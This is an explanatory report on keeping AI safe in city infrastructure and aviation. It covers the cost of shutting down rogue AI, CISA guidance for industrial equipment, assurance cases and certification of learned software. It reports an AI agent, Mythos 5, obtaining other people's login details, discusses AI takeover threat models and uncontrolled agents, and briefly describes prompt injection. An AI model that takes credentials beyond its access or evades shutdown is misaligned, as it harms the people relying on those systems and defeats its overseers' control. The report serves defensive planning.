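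Stopping an agent is harder if it has obtained other people's login details, as Mythos 5 did. Staff then have to find every machine it can still use. If they can't, they may have to switch off servers that also run the city's traffic model, payments and patient records. Recovery could be slow, as it was after the fire in Daejeon, where staff had shut down most of the affected systems themselves. Cutting the network instead could also cut off the people trying to fix the problem, as happened during the Rogers outage.

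Suppose a shutdown costs the city *S*, the agent would cause harm *H* if left alone, *p* is the chance that it really is dangerous, and *e* is the chance that the shutdown would stop it. Looking only at expected cost, the city should switch off the servers when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *S*

If the shutdown costs €20 million and would certainly work, and the possible harm is €1 billion, the city should act once the probability of harm is above 2 percent. If copies of the AI system elsewhere reduce the shutdown's chance of success to one half, the threshold rises to 4 percent. In practice officials would know none of these numbers well, and an official who blacks out hospitals over a false alarm will probably lose their job. But if the city sets up local fallbacks for the main services in advance and so reduces the cost of a shutdown to €2 million, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4 percent, and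 officials can act on a much weaker suspicion.

Estimating *p* could take days. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it, and even then RAND gave them no motive. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Christiano expects the public to be confused as well. He says in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) that people may not be able to tell whether an AI, a government or a technology company is causing the trouble.

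In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system fast enough. They consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, the case where cutting the power would make most sense. Officials would first have to find the machines, and backup generators could then keep them running. If the company did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

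Countering an AI system that had already spread around the world would call for more drastic measures. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a country could in principle try quickly and alone.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. The pulse would hit the kerbside controllers and water pumps along with the servers, so the city would lose its fallbacks and its main systems at the same time.

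Another way to try to stop the AI would be to shut down the global internet. No single switch could do this, because the internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. A shutdown would stop the AI's copies from communicating, but they could keep running on the computers they had already reached. Card payments would fail, and traffic signals would run on stored timings until the internet was restored.

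The third is tool AI, a specialised system that would find and fight the rogue one. The tool's own mistakes could cause outages because it would have to act inside the same hospitals and utilities, even though this option sounds gentler.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of the three measures reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects and very high practical barriers. All three would cause much of the damage to a city that people fear the AI might cause. They could make sense only against a threat to humanity as a whole, and even then might fail.

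### Takeover or today's attacks?

Christiano said in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thinks the odds would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he expects them to be more careful. He said that he has no model behind the number and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

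In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A steady 4 percent a year would total 11.5 percent over three years, so his estimates imply about 6 percent a year in the second and third years. This fits his view that much of the risk lies further ahead.

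Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, thinks talk of such catastrophes distracts from attacks that are already happening. He says in the Financial Times article, relayed by Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, that the situation is not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most realise. Lee expects attacks on industrial equipment to kill people, and says he agrees with AI leaders who predict deaths, though for different reasons.

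Lee has the better evidence about the present. People attacked water systems in 2026, and no AI agent is known to have done so without orders. But past attacks are limited evidence about systems that don't exist yet, and the agents of 2026 did things their developers had not predicted. Both men also have interests to consider. Dragos sells protection against the attacks that worry Lee. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave it there. Christiano also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might incline him to play down the risk.

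The disagreement matters less to a water utility than it seems to. Disconnecting exposed controllers, watching the network at night and keeping a manual mode would help against a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that has misunderstood its task. The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins argues on his blog, MalwareTech, that familiar defences stop even very fast attacks and that none of them needs AI.

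How much a city should spend on preparing to switch off a shared data centre depends on which view is right. On Lee's view, the money would do more good at the pumping stations, because defenders can usually deal with a human intruder without switching the data centre off. If Christiano is right, the city may have to switch it off at short notice, and would need to have practised running without it.

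## What must be shown before AI may run industrial equipment?

A city that has practised running without its AI can better decide how much control to give it. The most detailed official advice on that decision is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. NSA (2025), which helped write the guidance, summarises it in six points. One is that operators should add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, so they should first show that the plant needs it.

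In the guidance's invented example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets, such as 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. The main risk is that a crew replaces a part too early. An AI system that opens valves needs a much stronger case, because its mistakes affect the equipment before anyone has checked them.

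### Six risks and their controls

The table matches the main risks to the controls that CISA and its partners recommend. The city examples are invented.

| Risk | Example in a city | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | False flow readings mislead a water model | Access controls, encryption, tests in which specialists try to fool the model |
| Drift | A new housing estate changes demand, so old forecasts get worse | Monitoring against known safe limits, regular updates and revalidation |
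| Unexplained outputs | A model advises stopping a pump and nobody can tell why | Models that are easier to interpret, logs of all inputs and outputs |
| False alarms | Staff check healthy pumps until they stop paying attention | Known error rates, alarms that give some context |
| Lost manual skill | After five years, nobody can balance the water network by hand | Training, written procedures, practice in checking AI against other sensors |
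| Vendor connections | A new controller contains AI that needs the internet | Contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off |

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a maintenance report. The model receives both its real instructions and the report as text, so it may mistake one for the other. Access controls don't help much if the report arrives through a normal channel, so the best protection is to limit what the model can do after reading it. CISA and its partners advise that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

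Retraining a model corrects drift, but the retrained model needs testing again. If the new training data come from the live plant, an intruder who slightly falsifies the readings for months could train the model to classify a dangerous pressure as normal.

Logs record a model's inputs and outputs, but often not why it produced those outputs. Researchers are developing tools to explain them, though CISA and its partners call it an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial use. Until they are, an engineer who can't explain a recommendation can still check it against a pressure gauge or the sound of the pump.

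The guidance suggests asking vendors whether a product can work without a constant connection to the maker's cloud. Under the guidance, vendors should also warn customers when they find that their AI can give bad advice. A large power company can insist on such terms, but a small town may have to buy jointly with its neighbours to get them.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network. A server inside the network sends copies of the readings to an AI system outside, and no outside computer can open a connection inwards. A data diode can enforce this physically, for example with a light transmitter on the inside, a receiver on the outside and no way to send a signal back. An attacker who took over the AI could then mislead the staff but couldn't reach the pumps through that connection.

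This works only for AI that gives advice. A model that sets pump speeds needs a path for commands to enter the system, which gives up much of the protection. The operator can restrict this path with a gateway that accepts, for example, only one number per pump, between 40 and 90 percent of full speed, at most once every five minutes. The operator would then have to show that every combination of permitted speeds is safe, because ten pumps running within their limits could together put too much pressure on an old main.

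CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide published in April with four other US departments and agencies, covers access more generally. A zero trust network checks who or what sent each request, even when the request comes from inside the network, and defenders assume that an intruder has already got in.

The guide warns that office security methods can be harmful in a plant. An ordinary network scan may knock an old controller offline, and a strict login system may lock out an operator during an emergency. The guide therefore calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests short-lived accounts that leave a detailed record. It generally recommends signing commands rather than encrypting them, so that an expired certificate doesn't have to stop the plant. It also recommends separating control systems from safety systems and designing each part of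 the network to run without outside connections.

These rules are for industrial equipment in general, but they transfer easily to AI. An operator can treat a model as another user, with its own identity in the logs and permission to do only its job. The NSA issued its own zero trust guidance this autumn, for defence and national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the guidance warns that adding AI to OT creates new risks and points of attack.

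### Testing in stages

CISA and its partners want operators to test AI on test equipment before using it on a live process. Early tests can be crude, which makes them quick to repeat. Later ones should use realistic equipment, such as real controllers connected to simulated pumps. The AI should move to the working plant for more tests only after these are done.

A useful intermediate step is shadow mode, in which the model receives live data but has no control over the plant. Engineers compare its recommendations with what the operators did. Because the data is real, this reveals problems that a simulation would miss, such as a valve that has stuck slightly for years. But it can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed the model's advice, and a trial that runs only in spring gives little evidence of how the model would perform in a heatwave.

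The guidance also asks the operator to set thresholds, before the model takes control, for returning the plant to ordinary automation or manual operation. For example, the plant might switch when a model's predictions of water pressure miss the measured pressure by more than 5 percent three times in a row. Loosening the threshold reduces needless switches but leaves a failing model in control for longer.

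The plant should also stay in fallback until someone finds the cause. Otherwise it may switch back and forth, as Amazon's servers did in Virginia. The threshold can't detect every problem. If an attacker falsifies the pressure sensor, the prediction and the measurement may agree while both are wrong.

In separate guidance issued in May, CISA (2026) and agencies from four allied countries recommended introducing AI agents gradually and with human oversight.

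### One real alarm in a hundred

A model can be 99 percent accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose it checks a pump once a minute, and one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. If the model detects 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal readings, it will average about 14 false alarms a day and one correct alarm a week.

In a million readings there are 100 faults, and the model catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 percent of the 999,900 normal readings, or 9,999 times. Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is about one in 102. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

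*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of readings that come from faults, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

One pump would produce about 14 false alarms a day and one real fault a week. Ten pumps would produce a false alarm about every ten minutes. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend about 12 hours a day on false alarms, and they would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. Automatic shutdown would be worse, because it would stop healthy pumps about a hundred times for each faulty one.

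Catching more faults would hardly help, because even if the model caught every one, 99 percent of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would make about half of the alarms real.

One simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, both readings would be wrong only 0.01 percent of the time, and the model would still catch 98 percent of faults that last long enough to be read twice. But a dirty sensor that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. If one false alarm in ten repeats a minute later, only about one double alarm in 11 is real. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a vibration sensor beside a thermometer, helps more because dirt on one doesn't affect the other.

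This calculation compares false alarms with the number of real faults, as CISA and its partners tell operators to do. A supplier that advertises "99 percent accuracy" has left out *b*, which the buyer usually has to work out from the plant's maintenance records.

### What the safety and security standards ask for

Industrial engineers had ways of deciding whether to trust control equipment long before machine learning. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, an engineer first lists what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Where the risk is too high, the engineer adds a safety function, such as a switch that stops a pump before a pipe bursts, and assigns it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 based on how much it must reduce the risk.

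The standard covers two kinds of failure. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers calculate how often it will fail. Design mistakes and software bugs are present from the start, so the standard requires careful specification, review, testing and control of later changes. The table gives the limits for a safety function that operates continuously or is needed often. The last column shows how long one unit would have to run without a dangerous failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit, if running it were the only evidence.

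| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

A thousand identical units could collect 340 years of experience in about four months, but the count would start again whenever the supplier retrained the model. For ordinary software, engineers rely heavily on the development process, in which they can trace each requirement to the code that meets it and to a test of that code. A learned model has millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can identify the ones that keep the pressure below a limit.

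Models also tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs rather than at random times. If a model has never seen a 42-degree day, every copy of it in the city may fail on the same afternoon. The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses ways to combine AI with functional safety. One is to let AI control the equipment and add a conventional safety function to guard against dangerous failures. The report sets no requirements.

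IEC 62443 is a series of standards about deliberate attacks on industrial systems. Under these standards, the owner divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections between them, called conduits. Each zone gets a target security level. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against attackers with simple methods and general skills, level 3 against attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against similar attackers with large resources and strong motivation. Other parts of the series cover suppliers' development methods and the security features of individual products.

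AI blurs the distinctions between these levels, which assume that knowledge of industrial systems is scarce. In Monterrey, a model supplied much of that knowledge. An owner who chose level 2 five years ago, assuming no expert would bother to attack a small waterworks, should reconsider.

The zones also work less well against attacks that use misleading data. A gateway can confirm that a reading came from the right sensor, in the right format, through the right conduit, but it can't detect that somebody has put a heater beside the sensor. Ordinary controllers have this problem too, but engineers can usually predict how a simple one will respond to a false reading, which is much harder with a learned model.

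### An assurance case for data-centre cooling

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Data-centre cooling is a good example because AI has controlled it for years and because overheating can shut down everything a city runs there.

Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Staff carried out the recommendations themselves but found that this took too much effort and supervision, so Google moved to direct AI control of the cooling at several sites, which it announced in 2018. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best ones that met the safety limits. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The cloud system checked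 its choices against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again on arrival. Operators could switch from AI control back to ordinary rules at any time.

Savings averaged about 30 percent after some months. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range and so accepted smaller savings than it might have got.

Later projects have been similarly cautious. Google DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent in trials at two commercial buildings in 2022. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained a model on a simulation of its data centres, which avoided experiments on live servers. In a pilot, the model cut supply fans' energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. These are the companies' own figures for savings, and they don't show how often the safety limits were needed.

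A short case for one imaginary data hall could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model may set water temperatures and fan speeds, and no setting it chooses can make the air entering the servers reach 40°C |
| Hazards | Too little cooling, false sensor readings, a lost connection, a bad update, an intruder who controls the model |
| Independent hard limits | A separate thermostat, with its own sensors and no network connection, starts the backup cooling at 32°C |
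| Evidence | Simulation, a summer in shadow mode, tests with disconnected sensors and links, regular tests of the thermostat |
| Fallback | Ordinary rule-based control, which takes over if the model is late, out of range or inaccurate |

The 32-degree limit depends on how fast the air warms and how long the backup cooling takes to start. Suppose air normally enters the servers at 25°C and warms by 1.5 degrees a minute if the cooling stops. After ten minutes it reaches 40°C and the servers shut down. If the backup cooling takes four minutes to reach full power, the air warms by another six degrees while it starts, so the thermostat has to switch it on by 34°C. Setting the limit at 32°C leaves some margin. The air would reach 32°C in less than five minutes, possibly before the model made its next decision.

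With the thermostat in place, nobody has to prove that the AI is always right. Suppose the city accepts overheating from a bad AI decision once in 100 years. It can meet that target if the AI needs the thermostat no more than once a year and the thermostat fails no more than one time in 100, which is the upper limit for level 2 when a safety function is rarely needed. Three years without the thermostat being needed would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the AI meets its part of the target. Ten similar halls could provide three years of experience in under four months, but winter months would provide little evidence about how the AI performs in July. Engineers can establish how often the thermostat fails from the failure rates of its parts and from regular tests.

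This argument fails if the same cause can make both the thermostat and the model fail. If both read the same sensor, one false reading defeats both. If the thermostat is on the same network as the model, an intruder may be able to change its limit. A bad update to the model could also overheat all three availability zones in a region on the same day if the same version cools all of them, so the operator should update one zone and wait before updating the next.

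The case also does not cover some kinds of harm. An intruder who kept the temperature below 32 degrees could waste electricity for months or wear out the chillers by switching them on and off. The operator would need separate limits for these harms, such as a minimum running time built into each chiller.

The fallback needs testing on a hot day with servers at full load, when the city will need it most. It also needs staff who remember how to use it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from a report by an industry group that campaigns for more spending on OT security, and it covers operators in general, whether or not they use AI. It still suggests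 that many planned fallbacks would not work for long in practice.

A city can lose access to its AI by using up its paid allowance. Cloud AI services usually charge by the token and limit how many a customer can use. In guidance issued in October, CISA and four allied agencies warned that attackers could deliberately use up an organisation's allowance. The agencies advised infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*.

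### Can a person approve every decision?

CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They give good reasons. People know things that sensors don't detect, and making decisions helps them maintain their skills. CISA and its partners also acknowledge that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can grow before operators notice them.

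A cooling system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each one would need almost ten hours a day. If one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer will see a bad one about every three and a half days. Most people would soon start approving recommendations without looking closely.

Approval can also become a bottleneck, as it did for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a similar concern from a NIST workshop of more than 400 participants, that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond.

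Human approval works much better for slow decisions. If a model proposes tomorrow's pumping schedule at noon, an engineer has the afternoon to question it. For fast decisions, people can approve limits in advance. San Anselmo's approved list of signal plans works this way. Engineers can study each plan properly once, and the software can then switch between them without further approval. But the list won't contain a plan for an emergency nobody imagined.

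An operator can also test whether human approval still catches bad recommendations. Airport scanners sometimes show security staff a fake image of a weapon to check that they are paying attention. A water company could add a few deliberately bad recommendations each month, blocked from reaching the pumps, and count how many its staff reject. If staff approve most of them, the company shouldn't claim human approval as a protection in its assurance case.

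The person approving a model's recommendation also needs information about the plant that doesn't come from the model. With only the model's summary, they can check whether the recommendation fits it, but not whether the summary is accurate.

### Advice without obligations or numbers

CISA and its partners state in a disclaimer that the December guidance is voluntary. The guidance also rarely gives numbers. It recommends that operators set thresholds but doesn't specify how high, and it says only that false alarms should be "rare". A company could follow every recommendation on paper and still set thresholds so loose that they never trigger.

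That freedom is partly sensible, because a safe pressure in one water network could burst the pipes in another. A city can fill the gap by writing the thresholds, the tests and the right to switch AI off into its purchase contracts. Voluntary documents can also gain force over time. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, notes that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade.

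The lack of suitable standards is harder to fix. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly address IT, and they point operators to three European documents on securing AI models, systems and data supply chains. An operator who followed all three would have a better-protected model but would still need to find out how pumps and other equipment behave when the model is wrong.

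NIST has started to work on this. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to that field. The profile is meant to address predictable behaviour, explanations, gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and safe failure. Examples include robots with conventional fail-safe controllers and optimisers that alert a supervisor as conditions get worse, which is close to the design of the cooling case. But the note only announces what NIST intends to write, and the general framework it would adapt is itself under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

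NIST's other drafts each cover part of the problem:

- NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the draft of a new edition, was open for comment until 30 November. NIST had earlier proposed adding advice on AI and machine learning, but AI is not among the main changes it announced with the draft.
- A preliminary profile from December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. It is about cybersecurity in organisations of all kinds.
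- A draft on AI data centres concentrates on access, management, computing and storage, so it will probably be of little help with the chillers.
- NIST plans to update its advice on responding to incidents, with a possible second part on AI that malfunctions or does something unintended when nobody has attacked it.

An operator who wants to install AI next year will therefore have to combine the December guidance with IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and decide alone what to do where they don't fit together. That is manageable for a data hall with a separate thermostat, but much harder for a water network in which no single device can detect whether the whole system is safe.

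## How is learned software approved for aircraft and air traffic control?

An airline has less freedom than a water company to decide how it uses AI, because a regulator must approve an aircraft's equipment before the plane carries passengers. That regulator is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU.

Aviation regulators now have applicants who want to fly software that learned its behaviour from data. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives two examples of what manufacturers want it for: interpreting camera images in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. Conventional engineering handles these tasks badly or less efficiently.

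### Failure classes and software levels

Aviation engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed, and the answer determines how much evidence the regulator needs.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, crew close to overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million | B |
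| Major | Much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | A broken reading light | None | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly one in ten of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it. Dividing the rate by 100 gives one in a billion per flight hour for each failure.

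As with industrial equipment, engineers calculate such rates only for hardware. For software, the standard DO-178C instead sets how carefully developers must work. It has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. A related standard, DO-278A, covers ground software, including air traffic control systems.

### A program whose lines explain nothing

Under DO-178C, developers write down what the system must do, break this into requirements detailed enough to program from, and link every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. They must remove or justify any line that serves no requirement.

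At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning sounds when an aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition false and one with only the wheel condition false.

A trained network can pass all of this without anyone learning how it will behave. The code that runs it mostly repeats a few operations (multiplying, adding and replacing negative results with zero), so one test input may run nearly every line. The network's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, about 21,000 even in a small collision-avoidance network, and nobody can trace these to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies the main gap in current certification as a detailed design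 that the machine develops and people can't readily understand.

Developers can still trace the requirements for the whole system, for the program that runs the neural network and for the hardware, but they need other evidence for the network's behaviour.

### Three billion hours

Testing looks like the obvious substitute. If a system fails at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a failure-free test must be long enough for this probability to fall to 5 percent:

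*T* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Testing for a limit of one failure per billion hours would take three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to complete the test. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

Simulated flights can run much faster than real ones, so a large computing centre could perhaps complete three billion hours. The result would only show that the network is safe in the simulator. If the simulator's designers had not thought of volcanic ash, for example, the network would not be tested on it.

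Lower levels require far fewer test hours. A limit of one major failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours to demonstrate, which a hundred airliners can fly in a year. Conventional Level A software hasn't been tested for three billion hours either, but it has the traced development process that a trained network lacks.

### Collision avoidance as a test case

When two airliners get too close, a system called TCAS II tells the pilots to climb or descend. It often gives unnecessary alerts. Its planned successor is ACAS X. Standards bodies published the ACAS X specification for airliners in 2018 and one for drones, which adds left and right turns, in 2020.

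ACAS X itself involves no trained network. Its designers described an encounter as a series of one-second steps in which the aircraft move partly at random. A collision costs a great deal in this model, and a needless alert costs a little. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and gives every possible instruction *a* in every situation *s* a score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

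Here *R* is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. *P* is the probability that the next situation will be *s*′, and the last term is the best score available from *s*′. The scores go into a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and gives the instruction with the highest score.

The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even after being shrunk about 180-fold, the horizontal table for drones would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has half a gigabyte. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less space.

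A network that reproduces the table almost perfectly can still output an instruction for a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft. To address this, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center pair the network with a list of its mistakes, a combination known as a safety net. They used two simplified, openly available versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

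They trained each network on the whole table, since it only had to memorise the table and would never be given a situation outside it. They then ran it on every entry and listed the correct instruction for each entry the network got wrong. In flight, the system would round the current situation to the nearest entry and check the list. It would use the network only if the list had no instruction for that entry.

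| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes stored, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and list | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The networks for climbs and descents are wrong on about one entry in 45, an error rate no regulator would accept in a collision-avoidance system. With the list added, the output matches the table on every entry. A worse network with its own list would be just as safe, but the list would take up more memory.

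Christensen and colleagues estimate the memory saving at almost three orders of magnitude for turns and slightly more than one for climbs and descents. That comparison favours their simplified systems because the 4-gigabyte system they use as a baseline is much fuller. A plain table storing one byte per entry, just enough to identify the best instruction, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets in both cases. A more compact list could shrink the larger safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, modestly smaller than the plain table. In its present form, the work is better evidence for the method of proof than for the memory saving.

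It is also unclear how well the method would scale. The simplified system for turns fixes the speed of both aircraft at about 118 knots, whereas the real specification covers speeds up to 600 knots. With the full range of conditions, each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion entries instead of 54,000. At the same error rate, each list would have about four million mistakes.

The guarantee also holds only at the table's entries. The table for turns has 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. A real aircraft's angles will nearly always fall between these values. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring entries, but the safety net rounds to the nearest one.

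Formal analysis can cover the inputs between tested cases. Each node in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network with 300 nodes has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive nodes. Within each combination, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. The program Reluplex rules out most combinations without examining them one by one, and its developers used it to prove ten safety properties of early ACAS X networks. One such property might be that the network never outputs a turn command when the other aircraft is far away.

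The work grows exponentially with the size of the network, and proving ten properties falls far short of proving that the network answers correctly everywhere. Damour and colleagues, whose safety net Christensen and colleagues later built on, proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and the moment of closest approach. Even this proof required 304,000 separate regions.

### When nobody has the right answers

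The safety net works because a complete table of correct instructions exists. Nobody has such a table for a camera used to detect other aircraft, because even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10^24,000 possible versions.

Developers first limit the software to a defined set of operating conditions, called its operational design domain. A camera system might work only in daylight, above 500 feet and with at least five kilometres of visibility. These limits exclude many difficult images, but the aircraft then needs a way to detect when it has left the permitted conditions. A pilot can see that night is falling but may not notice that haze has cut visibility to four kilometres.

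The training and test data have to cover the permitted conditions. Suppose seven factors matter, such as light, cloud, background and the other aircraft's distance, and each is divided into six ranges, making 279,936 combinations. A million images would average fewer than four per combination, and many combinations would probably have none. Images from the same flight also resemble one another, so a million images may amount to only a few thousand independent tests. Covering every pair of conditions is much easier, since there are only 756 pairs, but this could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

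Testing a model measures its error rate on the test data, but EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA acknowledges this is difficult, because the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

A simple monitor can cover part of what remains. For example, a learned system might use a camera to guide an aircraft to the runway. Conventional software, developed to a high assurance level, compares that guidance with the runway's radio beam and disconnects the camera system if the two differ too much. If the camera system gives dangerous guidance once in 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss no more than one such case in a million if dangerous guidance is to go undetected only once in a billion hours. That is a demanding requirement, and as with the separate thermostat in a data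 hall, the monitor works only if it and the camera system don't fail for the same reason.

Monitors are much less useful for detecting traffic. A monitor can reject a report of an aircraft moving impossibly fast, but without its own sensor it can't detect an aircraft that the camera system missed.

### The rules in late 2026

Europe has the more detailed proposals. EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much is left to people. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human involvement while it runs. These levels are separate from the software levels of DO-178C, so a Level 1 assistant could still have to meet a very strict software level if a pilot relied on it near the ground.

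In November 2025 EASA proposed its first AI rules, which set general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics for AI at Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to each part of aviation. In June 2026 it also published a draft of its technical guidance, extended to cover Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

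The FAA takes a more gradual approach and prefers to learn from individual projects, starting with modest ones. This avoids strict rules for technology that may soon change, but early applicants can't know in advance what evidence will be enough. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out how the agency wants to bring AI into aircraft, but *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that it contains no dates. EASA's roadmap forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of their work on flight-deck automation and routes to approval.

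Both regulators have worked on a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE set up the committee in 2019. Its August 2025 draft covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before installation. It covers functions only up to Level C, which is consistent with the limits of testing, since Level C functions are about the most serious ones whose failure rates anyone could confirm by flying. The best-studied example of a neural network in aviation is collision-avoidance software, which the draft excludes because such software usually has to meet the stricter Level B.

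The first American ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE lists a target of 31 December. In August, Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming.

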